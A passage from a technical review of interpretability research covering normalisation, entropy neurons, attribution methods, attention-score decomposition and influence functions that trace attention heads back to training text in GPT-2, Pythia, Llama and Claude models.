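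Neuron 417 in layer 23 suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, yet the more active it is, the closer the output comes to the unigram distribution. This is surprising because one would expect promoting common tokens to have that effect. Stolfo and colleagues explain that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. If "the" makes up 5% of the corpus and the model gives it 8%, lowering its probability brings the output closer to the unigram distribution. The neuron would have the same effect if the model gave too much probability to common tokens only in the contexts that activate the neuron, so the model need not do this on average.

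The evidence for these neurons covers more of the path from training data to output than most, because the team measured the statistic on the training corpus and tested its effect on the output with an intervention. The evidence doesn't explain how training gave the neurons this role. Someone who looked only at neuron 417's output weights would get its effect backwards.

### Rare tokens in the first layer

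Normalisation also acts at the start of the network, before the first attention heads read the embeddings. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied this step in GPT-2 Small by analysing the weights, without running the model on any text. Their paper, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, is about how models join the pieces of words that the tokenizer has split, such as "sap" and "iens".

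Rare tokens tend to have embeddings with higher variance. The rank correlation between a token's count in OpenWebText and the variance of its embedding was −0.63. Since $\sigma$ is the square root of the variance (apart from $\epsilon$), normalisation divides the embeddings of rare tokens by larger numbers. Embedding lengths varied noticeably before this step (variance 0.19) and were practically identical after it.

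A frequency signal nevertheless survives, because normalisation changes the length of a vector but leaves its direction alone (once the mean has been subtracted). One part of a head's attention score depends only on the earlier token and is the same whichever token is current:

$$\frac{b\cdot e_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $e_j$ is the earlier token's embedding and $b$ is a fixed vector computed from the biases and weights of the query-key pathway. In head 7, this term had a rank correlation of −0.68 with token frequency, so the head tends to give rare tokens higher scores. In head 1 the correlation was only −0.31. Head 7 was also the best of the 12 heads at matching bigram statistics. For example, when the current token is "iens", head 7 gives high scores to tokens that often come just before "iens", such as "sap".

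So a researcher who measured only the lengths of normalised embeddings would wrongly conclude that the first layer had lost information about frequency. But a correlation between a head's scores and frequency doesn't show that those scores affect the model's predictions. The term also exists only because GPT-2 adds biases when it computes queries, and Kamoda and colleagues note that newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 do not.

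### Taking normalisation out

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed layer normalisation from all four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the models still worked. They replaced the standard deviation $\sigma$ with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, which makes the operation linear. Replacing $\sigma$ everywhere at once destroyed the model's performance, so they replaced it in one place at a time and trained the model briefly after each step. They started with the inputs to the feed-forward layers and finished with the normalisation before the output. An extra term in the loss penalised differences in the standard deviation between positions.

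The table shows the loss on a version of the Pile that excludes sequences with tokens absent from OpenWebText. The middle column is for models that had the same amount of extra training but kept normalisation.

| Model | Original | Extra training, with normalisation | Extra training, without normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
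| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

A later study, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), removed all 25 normalisation steps from a GPT-2-sized model that used a different attention function, and the loss rose by only 0.0087.

Baroni and colleagues' results support the claim that GPT-2 models can learn to do without normalisation. They give weaker support to the paper's broader conclusion that normalisation can't play a substantial role in language modelling, because the original model does use it. Disabling any of the three strongest entropy neurons raised the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation. This difference is also good evidence that these neurons work by changing $\sigma$.

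Average loss also does not reflect all of the damage. Every model without normalisation was overconfident, and in GPT-2 Medium the output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Longer training did not close the remaining gap in loss. On the unfiltered Pile, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.44 to 130 because the model was extremely confident and wrong on a very small number of sequences. This is a serious drawback for a study of word frequency, since the effects of rarity should be easiest to see in unusual text. Average loss also gives little weight to rare tokens.

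The normalisation just before the output seems to have a separate role. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) proved in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* that with this step, the model can't reduce its loss just by making the final vector longer. Without it, whenever the right token already has the highest logit, a longer vector makes the logits larger, which raises the model's confidence and lowers the loss. Training therefore keeps increasing the logits, which may explain part of the overconfidence in the GPT-2 models.

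Kanavalau and colleagues trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on children's stories and gradually replaced normalisation with fixed scaling. Replacing every normalisation step except the final one raised the loss by about 0.7–1.5%. The increase was about 0.8–1.8% when they replaced the final step too, but only if they added a loss term that kept the size of the final vector steady. Baroni and colleagues used a similar term, so in both studies a training penalty did part of what normalisation had done.

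### Direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues used their models to test two common interpretability methods. One of them, direct logit attribution, estimates how much one component contributes to each logit. The researcher runs the model, saves the final $\sigma$, divides the component's output by it and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. The method depends on treating the saved $\sigma$ as a constant. Yu and colleagues found their "memory head" with a similar projection.

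To find the true direct effect, one has to subtract the component's output $c$ from the final stream $r$ and normalise again:

$$\text{direct effect}=W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r)-W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r-c)$$

Baroni and colleagues compared the estimated and measured direct effects of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the logit of the correct token. The average error was 49% of the average size of the measured effect, and it was zero in the model without normalisation.

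The error must be zero when $\sigma$ is constant, because the two calculations are then identical. The 49% average error in the original model means that ranking its heads by direct logit attribution could be seriously wrong, although large errors on a few heads could also produce that average. The calculations disagree partly because they measure different things. Removing a head takes away its support for particular tokens, but it also changes $\sigma$, which rescales what every other component contributes. We may want to leave out this rescaling if we are asking which words a head promotes, but we need to include both effects to find out whether the head makes the model more likely to output a common word.

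Studying a model without normalisation avoids the problem, but the explanation then applies to a different network. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600 with normalisation, but stays between about 300 and 500 without it.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching, which needs a separate run for every component. Let $M$ be the output we care about, such as a logit difference, and let $\delta$ be the change that patching would make to a component's activation $a$. The method estimates the effect from the gradient of $M$, which measures how fast $M$ changes for a tiny change in $a$:

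$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)\approx\nabla_a M\cdot\delta$$

One backward pass gives the gradients for all components. The estimate is accurate only if $M$ changes at a constant rate from $a$ to $a+\delta$.

Researchers had long suspected that normalisation was a major cause of this method's errors. Baroni and colleagues tested this with 480 prompts like the one about John and Mary, patching the residual stream before each layer. Removing normalisation didn't make the estimates more accurate.

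Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, offer a likely explanation. They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. A model without normalisation still has the softmax in every attention head and the non-linear functions in every feed-forward layer. Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $M$, which describe how the rate of change itself changes. For large patches, they split $\delta$ into several steps and apply the correction at each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

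In the four-entry example without $\beta$, adding the entropy neuron's output lowers the favourite's logit from 1.41 to 1.

| Method | Estimated change in the favourite's logit |
|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 0 |
| Attribution patching with the correction | −0.71 |
| The same, in two steps | −0.48 |
| Actual change | −0.41 |

Direct logit attribution gives zero because the entries the neuron writes to have no direct effect on the output. Attribution patching gives zero because adding a tiny amount to those entries barely changes $\sigma$, even though adding a large amount does change it. So normalisation can make a method fail completely on a particular neuron without being the method's main source of error overall.

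Some newer methods hold $\sigma$ constant on purpose. *RelP* (2025) does so when it calculates gradients and reports more faithful results than ordinary attribution patching. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does the same and also treats the attention pattern as a constant. Holding $\sigma$ constant may be a good choice for finding most circuits, but it would again give the neuron in the example above a score of zero.

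### From co-occurrence to confidence

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) describe a small model in which one can follow a statistic from the training data through attention and normalisation to the output. They started from the observation that, in many language models, a linear probe can separate true statements from false ones on quite different subjects, and asked how a model could learn this distinction from text alone.

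One hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Annotators had labelled about 2.1% of events in a collection of news articles as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is indirect, since an article can truthfully report that an event did not happen.

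Each training sequence in the experiment has a subject, an answer, a second subject and a second answer, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In most sequences both answers are the usual ones for their subjects, and in the rest both are random. "True" means that the answer is the one that most often accompanies the subject, so it is a co-occurrence statistic. A model that can detect whether the first answer is true can better predict whether the second will be.

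In the simplest version, the model has one layer that attends equally to all tokens so far. If we use brackets for a token's vector and make all the learned coefficients equal to 1, the output-value pathway ends up writing roughly the following:

| Token read | Added to the stream |
|---|---|
| France | [Paris] − [France] |
| Paris | [France] − [Paris] |
| Rome | [Italy] − [Rome] |

For "France, Paris", the two contributions cancel. For "France, Rome", four vectors remain, and their sum has a length of 2 if each has a length of 1 and they are all perpendicular. Suppose everything else in the stream also has a length of 2 and is perpendicular to that sum. The whole vector then has a length of 2 after the true pair and 2.83 after the false one, so after normalisation the signal for "Tokyo" is 1.41 times as strong if the first pair was true. An entropy neuron lowers confidence in much the same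 way, by making the vector longer.

The team proved that, for this solution, a linear probe can separate true from false sequences at the first answer if and only if the model has normalisation. This is because cancellation changes the length of the vector, which a linear probe can't read directly, and normalisation turns that change into differences in the individual entries.

They found the same pattern in a one-layer model with learned embeddings and attention, trained on data in which 99% of sequences were true. A linear classifier could tell true sequences from false ones after normalisation, but did no better than chance before it. The model had memorised the usual answers within 1,000 batches, but the separation between true and false appeared only after about 7,500. The separation didn't appear when every training sequence was true.

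The role of normalisation is therefore well established in the toy model, but the evidence from Llama-3-8B is much less specific. Putting false rather than true sentences before a question lowered the probability of the right answer, by a factor of about 4.6 in one comparison. A linear classifier distinguished true from false statements with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers, and pushing the vectors towards the "true" side made the right answer more likely. The direction that separates true from false statements therefore affects the output, but the team did not test whether normalisation produces it. Llama also has feed-forward layers, which could compare the stated answer with the stored one on their own.

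Ravfogel and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and say that its mechanism is probably not the only one. The mechanism could be tested on the GPT-2 models without normalisation. If a probe could separate true from false statements in the original models but not in these, normalisation would probably be responsible for the separation. If the probe succeeded in both, the models without normalisation would have to compute the difference another way.

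### Larger models and RMSNorm

Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the entries without first subtracting their mean, and usually has no $\beta$. Entropy neurons should still work because RMSNorm keeps the division, and Stolfo and colleagues found them in LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. However, Tighidet and colleagues found that the neurons in Llama-3-8B that write to ignored directions can have smaller output weights than other neurons. Searching for neurons with unusually large weights, which worked for GPT-2, could therefore miss them.

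In GPT-2 Small, a longer vector makes $\beta$ matter more and so favours common words. If a model has no output bias such as $\beta$, a longer vector instead shrinks all the logits towards zero and makes the probabilities more equal.

Most of the other findings come from small models. Stolfo and colleagues report token frequency neurons only in GPT-2 Small and in Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. The largest model from which Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation has 1.5 billion parameters, and the 49% error comes from GPT-2 Small. Kanavalau and colleagues removed RMSNorm only from models with at most 30 million parameters. It's unclear whether a large model with RMSNorm could adapt as easily to its removal, or how inaccurate direct logit attribution would be in such a model.

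In larger models, some entries of the last layer's vector act like a frequency bias. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and looked for entries that are extreme on most inputs. In Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 entries met their criterion. Setting these to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens the model predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only those 36 entries, the model predicted "the" for about 30% of 50,000 prompts.

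These entries act much like a constant. They supported "the" about as strongly when the model predicted "States" as when it predicted "the", but the rest of the vector outweighed them when it predicted "States". Five of the eight models showed this pattern, and four of those five use RMSNorm. The frequencies came from Wikipedia text because most of the training corpora were not available.

In Pythia-12B, the extreme entries coincide with unusually large values in the output weights of the last feed-forward layer and in the final $\gamma$ and $\beta$. In Llama-3-8B, only the feed-forward weights seem to cause them. Macocco and colleagues leave open whether these entries and the token frequency neurons are parts of the same mechanism.

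## Why is it hard to explain where attention looks?

Attribution graphs hold attention weights and normalisation factors fixed. They can therefore show what a head copied from one position to another, but not why it attended to the position it copied from. If a corpus statistic acts by changing where a head attends, the graph leaves out that effect. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes why models attend where they do as the biggest question remaining after their work on attention at Anthropic.

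### A frequent associate draws attention away

Suppose the prompt is "Nokia, not Google, owns Bell Labs. Bell Labs is owned by", and one head at "by" copies company names to the output. An earlier head has moved information about Bell Labs to "by". To keep the example small, we ignore every token except "Nokia" and "Google" and divide the head's score for each into three parts. The numbers are invented.

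| Part of the attention score | "Nokia" | "Google" |
|---|---|---|
| The token is a company name | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The prompt says this company is the owner | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| The company often appears with Bell Labs in the corpus | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Attention weight after softmax | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Without the third part, the totals would be 3.0 and 2.0, and the two weights would be swapped. So the co-occurrence statistic determines which name the head mostly copies.

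An attribution graph for this prompt would show a strong connection from the token "Google" to the logit for "Google" and a weaker one from "Nokia" to its own logit. It would show no connection through this head from the Bell Labs information at "by", because that information affects only the attention weights. Activation patching can capture this effect if the model recomputes attention after the patch, but it measures only the total effect of the change and doesn't identify which part of the attention score is responsible.

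In real models, too, some words draw attention away from others. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention head in GPT-2 Small. One resulting feature is active when the current token is "com" and "://" appeared earlier, as in a web address. If the text also contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://" and weakens the feature.

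Friedman and colleagues tested such cases in the first layer by adding one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of a text. On average, the feature's activation fell further with each copy. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that contained a pattern like "://" and "com" also contained its distractor. That is a kind of co-occurrence count, but they didn't test whether words that occur together more often distract the head more.

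### Writing a score as a sum over pairs of features

The score in the Bell Labs example came already divided into parts. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, showed how to obtain such parts from a real model. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so that the vector at position $i$ is approximately a sum of feature directions $d_m$, each multiplied by its activation $a_m(i)$. A score before the softmax is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query-side vector and also in the key-side vector. We can therefore multiply out the two sums:

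$$\frac{(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\approx\sum_{m,n}a_m(i)\,a_n(j)\,\frac{(W_Qd_m)\cdot(W_Kd_n)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Each term pairs one feature at the current position with one at the attended position. Further terms cover biases and what the autoencoders failed to reproduce, so all the terms add up to the exact score. The team calls these terms query-key attributions. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each connection in an attribution graph, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

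In one word-association example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In the attribution graphs for both prompts, the features that lead to the answer receive input from fairly generic noun features and banana features at the token "banana". These inputs differ a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers.

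Different heads carry the information in each case. What the team calls concordance heads attend from "yellow" to "banana", while discordance heads attend from "red" to "banana". The query-key attributions show that this happens because pairing yellow features with banana features raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, and pairing red with banana does the reverse.

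The team then changed only these heads' queries, weakening a yellow feature and strengthening a red one. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is good evidence that an association between two words can affect an answer by changing where heads attend.

The heads' response to "banana" and "yellow" isn't evidence that the association reflects a count of how often the words co-occur. They probably do co-occur often, but so do "banana" and "split", and "split" doesn't name a property of bananas. Comparing words that appear equally often with "banana", some that name its properties and some that don't, could show whether the heads respond to co-occurrence or to properties. The same heads also help to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so they seem to test for consistency in general. The link between bananas and yellow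 may already be present in the features they compare.

### Finding the dimensions behind one relation

A long list of feature pairs is only as good as the autoencoders behind it. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do without them by looking for one relation at a time. Suppose the relation is that the query asks for a category and the attended word belongs to it. The researcher collects many query vectors $q$ and key vectors $k$, some where the categories match and some where they don't, and computes

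$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}[\,qk^\top\mid\text{match}\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,qk^\top\mid\text{no match}\,]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two entries. The first is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second is always 3. If fruit and animals are equally common, the calculation gives

$$\Delta C=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&9\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

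The second entry contributes 9 to every score, so it has nothing to do with the match. The subtraction removes it, even though it was much larger. The remainder has one rank-one component, so the relation takes up one dimension. In a real head, splitting $\Delta C$ into rank-one components gives the number of dimensions and their directions in the queries and keys.

Lee and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1-8B Instruct. They studied heads that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. In these heads, each of five categories, including fruits, animals and vehicles, needed a single dimension. Swapping this part of the keys between two words moved attention from, for example, a fruit to an animal. This worked much better than swapping random dimensions but didn't move all the attention.

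In another experiment, the prompts put nine objects in nine boxes and then asked where one object was. Some attention heads found the right box partly by its place in the order, which took two or three dimensions, and partly by the object's identity, which took nine or ten. Changing either part moved some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it.

The method can find only relations that the researcher has thought of in advance. In artificial tests, it also recovered the right number of dimensions for two relations only when the head had enough dimensions for both. When it had too few, the head represented the relations in overlapping directions.

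### Which earlier components made the head attend

An attention score also depends on earlier layers, which wrote the vectors that the head compares. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a method for tracing this dependence, and *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) made the method more precise.

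The newer version starts from one head and a pair of positions it attends between. It splits the head's combined query-key matrix into rank-one terms, each with one direction on the query side and one on the key side. The output of each earlier model component along each direction is a candidate signal. The method ranks these signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight drops below a threshold. It counts the removed signals as causes of the attention, then repeats the procedure for the heads that wrote them.

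The older version measured effects on the score before the softmax, while the newer one measures effects on the attention weight itself, so a signal counts only if it favours this position over others. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, this change and a more exact definition of signals reduced the average number of connections from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 Small and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

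The team also had a language model describe each signal, using passages from the Pile in which the signal was strong. By their test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test is fairly lenient, since a description passes if a language model then judges that it fits those passages significantly more often than random ones.

In one trace, Gemma-2 2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The feed-forward layer in layer 17 writes a signal at the last token, "is", that makes a head in the next layer attend to "Dallas". The automatic label for this signal mentions geographic associations. The head then moves information about Austin to the last token.

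The method traces a signal back to the feed-forward layer that wrote it, but not to what caused the layer to write it, so it can't show which stored association, if any, the layer used. This limits the trace at a natural place to look for the influence of a co-occurrence count.

In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) also trace predictions back through feed-forward layers. They keep the attention weights at their observed values but assign credit for a prediction to the components that built the queries and keys, as well as to those that supplied the copied content. To check the method, they scored how strongly each component affects the later layers that use its output, then cut those connections in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the scores had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 with the damage caused by the cuts.

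However, by convention the method splits credit equally among queries, keys and copied content, so it can't show whether a statistic mattered more for where a head attended or for what it copied.

### Training a model to attend less

Another option is to change the model so that there is less to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) gave each head a gate for every pair of positions. A closed gate blocks all information between the two. They then trained the model further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the loss close to a target slightly above its original value.

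GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its connections between positions, with a target loss of 3.50, compared with 3.48 for the original model. After further training on Dolma, OLMo-7B kept 0.44%, with a target loss of 2.29, compared with 2.25 for the original.

To see whether this made the models easier to explain, the team built ten attribution graphs for GPT-2 and identified which heads carried each connection between features. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five key-query pairs in the sparse model carried 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the prediction "small". Their keys depended on features for both "opposite" and "large". In the original model, more than forty heads carried the same share.

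The explanation applies to a retrained network, as with the GPT-2 models without layer normalisation. The original may have used connections that the sparse network replaced. Training again minimises average loss, and closing a gate that matters only for a few unusual names barely increases that average.

### A head on one task and on ordinary text

All these methods can mislead a researcher who studies a head on only one kind of prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for examining what a head does across a broad range of text, and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

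Earlier work found a head that helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. Another head had seemed to select the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It appears, more generally, to find content that the model is about to repeat.

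A third head is more relevant to corpus statistics, because a strong association lowers its attention. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more strongly from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

The weights explain this, because they turn a positive similarity between countries and their own cities into a negative one. In the residual stream, the average cosine similarity between their vectors is 0.17. After the query-key transformation it is −0.47, while for cities in other countries it is close to zero. A researcher who assumed words that often appear together always attract attention to each other would take this head as evidence that association has no effect, when association may be reducing attention.

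The head's behaviour is much less clear on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. When the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to "a". The attention depended on both countries, although neither "Ivory" nor "a" would suggest Zambia to a reader.

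### Products, competition and shared work

Part of the difficulty is that the attention score is a sum of products, each combining a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. If 100 features are active at each position, the sum has 10,000 terms. If a query feature has strength 2 and a key feature has strength 3, and their product adds 6 to the score, removing either feature removes the whole 6, so there is no unique way to divide the credit between them.

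Researchers would prefer to explain attention with a short list of simple pairs, each with one query direction and one key direction. Jermyn and colleagues tried this but couldn't closely reproduce attention patterns with a reasonably small number of active pairs. However many pairs they allowed, roughly a thousand that performed induction contributed nearly all of the reconstruction. Some heads may need many dimensions at once even if they perform only one function, which is how Luger and colleagues tentatively describe the multiple-choice head.

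Softmax adds a second complication because it depends only on the differences between scores. In the Bell Labs example, being a company name adds 2.0 to the scores of both names. This is the largest contribution to the score for "Nokia", but it doesn't affect which of the two names gets more attention. An explanation of why a head attended to one position therefore has to compare that position's score with the scores of the others.

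Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position but have no automatic way to pick out the important competitors. Luger and colleagues have so far studied one pair of positions at a time. They point out that they would therefore miss a rule like the one in the tea and coffee example, where a head attended to the day only if "Bob" was absent.

Several heads may also perform one function together. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces that can span all the heads in a layer. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of query and key pieces. One pair made the model attend to recent tokens. When the team removed its query piece, attention to those tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly.

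It's unclear how common it is for attention features to be spread across several heads. Jermyn and colleagues approximated an attention layer with learned features. When they restricted each feature to a single head, they needed about two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, which they took as moderate evidence that features are shared across heads. But a year later, Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case in a real language model where a behaviour is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only across several. The recent-token result may not qualify, since one of its heads is easy to recognise on its own.

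Heads can also compensate for one another, as attention layers do in factual recall. In a test of how Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change roughly 3–10% of the heads to alter the prediction. When they held the remaining heads' attention fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

### Adding the counts

No study has yet combined any of these methods with counts from a training corpus. Some of the necessary materials are available, since Pythia, Bushnaq and colleagues' model, and Draye and colleagues' sparse OLMo-7B were all trained on open corpora. Kamoda and colleagues related one part of GPT-2's attention scores to token frequency, and Im and colleagues derived the early query-key matrix from corpus statistics. But neither study shows that corpus counts affect where a trained model attends and, through that, what it answers.

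*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes a head that attends from a repeated "John" to the first one, and a part of its weights that responds mainly to that name. Removing this part largely suppressed the attention. The same analysis found no part specific to "Mary". Perhaps a name needs to be common enough in training to get weights of its own. Researchers could test this by counting many names in an open corpus.

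To study co-occurrence, an experimenter could adapt the matched pairs suggested for activation patching, using one subject, such as Bell Labs, and two companies that differ mainly in how often they appear with it. Each prompt would include both companies, and the experimenter would try both orders because distance affects attention. For each head, they would take the attention score for the company that appears with the subject more often and subtract the score for the other. Over many subjects, they could check whether this difference changes with the ratio of the two co-occurrence counts. The difference could rise with the ratio in some heads and fall in others, as the head for countries and cities suggests.

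Contrastive covariance would be a good next step, using names that often appear together as the matching cases and names that rarely do as the rest. If heads respond to a general signal that two names belong together, the relation might take up only a few dimensions. If they store thousands of separate associations, each in its own direction, averaging over the pairs would make them hard to distinguish. Query-key attributions would then be more useful, provided the autoencoders have features for the individual names.

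To test whether the co-occurrence statistic affects the answer through attention, the experimenter would remove the relevant part of the query and leave the content that the heads copy unchanged. They would also need to hold attention fixed and remove the association from the copied content. The statistic could influence both pathways, and the two experiments would show how much each contributes.

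An experimenter may not know which words to count. In the passage about Zambia, the number of times "Ivory" occurs near "a" would explain nothing. The experimenter would first have to trace the information at "a" back to the name of the charity, and then decide whether to count occurrences of that name, of "Zambia", or of every word in the corpus that activates the same feature.

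## Can a component be traced back to the training text that produced it?

A researcher could find out which documents shaped an attention head by retraining the model without each one in turn and checking whether the head changes, but a training corpus contains far too many documents for that. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model. Researchers have mostly used them to explain a model's predictions, but *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses them to trace individual attention heads back to training text.

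### Influence functions

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ training samples. We now give one sample $z$ a little extra weight in the average and train to the new minimum. The influence of $z$ on some quantity $f$, such as the loss on a test sentence, is the rate at which $f$ changes as the extra weight grows from zero:

$$\mathcal I(z,f)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal L(z,\theta^*)$$

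The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla\mathcal L(z,\theta^*)$ is the direction in weight space that makes the model worse at predicting $z$, and the minus sign reverses it. The Hessian $H$, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss, measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights leave the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse makes the predicted movement large in directions where the average loss rises slowly and small where it rises steeply. $\nabla f$ then converts the movement of the weights into a change in $f$. Removing $z$ changes $f$ by about $-\mathcal I/N$.

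For example, suppose a model with a single weight $\theta$ is trained on 100 sentences containing "peanut", 80 of which continue with "butter", and predicts "butter" with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The loss is lowest at $p=0.8$. If we take $p$ as $f$, then $\nabla f$ and $H$ both equal $p(1-p)=0.16$ and cancel, so each sentence's influence is the negative of its loss gradient. The gradient is −0.2 for a sentence with "butter" and 0.8 for one without, so their influences are 0.2 and −0.8.

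| Sentences removed | Predicted $p$ | Actual $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| One with "butter" | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| One without "butter" | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| 40 with "butter" | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| All 80 with "butter" | 0.64 | 0 |

The estimates are very accurate for single sentences but poor for large groups. A ranking by size of influence would also put the 20 sentences without "butter" first, even though the model predicts "butter" because of the other 80.

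Barez and colleagues explain that the plain formula performs poorly on real networks because a trained network is rarely at an exact minimum and $H$ often has no stable inverse. Researchers commonly replace $H$ with $G+\lambda I$, where $G$ is an approximation to the curvature that is never negative, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number. The score then estimates what would happen if $z$ counted for more while the model's weights and its other predictions stayed close to their current values. For a model with a billion weights, the matrix would have a billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it layer by layer with products of much smaller matrices.

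### From a prediction to a component

Chen and colleagues change the formula in two ways. They replace the loss on a test sentence with a score $f_{\text{probe}}$ for how well one component does its job, and they take all gradients only with respect to that component's weights, $\theta_c$:

$$\mathcal I_{\text{MDA}}(z)=-\nabla_{\theta_c}\mathcal L(z)^\top\,\hat H_{\theta_c}^{-1}\,\nabla_{\theta_c}f_{\text{probe}}$$

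They apply it to two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one. Its score is the average attention it gives that token in random sequences, and $\theta_c$ contains only its query and key weights. For an induction head, they feed the model a sequence of random tokens and then repeat it. The score is how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token that followed the current one the first time, and $\theta_c$ includes both the query-key and output-value pathways. Because the tokens are random, memorised word pairs can't raise the score.

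A simpler score for induction heads, which measured only where the head attends, identified less effective training text. Apparently, text that shapes where a head attends does not always shape what it copies.

The method is designed to count only a text's direct effect on the chosen head. Induction heads rely on previous-token heads in earlier layers, so a document that strengthens one of those earlier heads may help an induction head a great deal and still receive a low score.

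### Retraining without the influential text

A high score is only an estimate, so Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. In each model they chose one induction head and one previous-token head, and scored every training sequence from the period in which the head formed. For the induction head in the smallest model, this was 1,024,000 sequences from 1,000 training steps. They then repeated the training in two versions. One ignored the updates from the highest-scoring sequences (at most about a tenth of the total), and the other inserted extra copies of them. Everything else, including the order of the data, stayed the same.

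Removing the influential sequences suppressed the heads or delayed their formation, and repeating the sequences made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random sequences had no such effect.

Random text is a weak control, because almost any text chosen for repetition might beat it. The team also inserted text that matched the influential sequences in bigrams, trigrams, entropy and source. The influential sequences still had the strongest effect, so the method seems to detect more than particular short phrases. The team used this control only when adding text, not when removing it.

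Retraining also showed that the heads depend little on any particular document. They eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential sequences. In the 14-million-parameter model, the induction head kept growing even when the team ignored a random 95% of the sequences in part of this period. Influential sequences from one stage of training could also replace those from another. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads form because of the training data as a whole, and that influential samples mainly change how fast they form.

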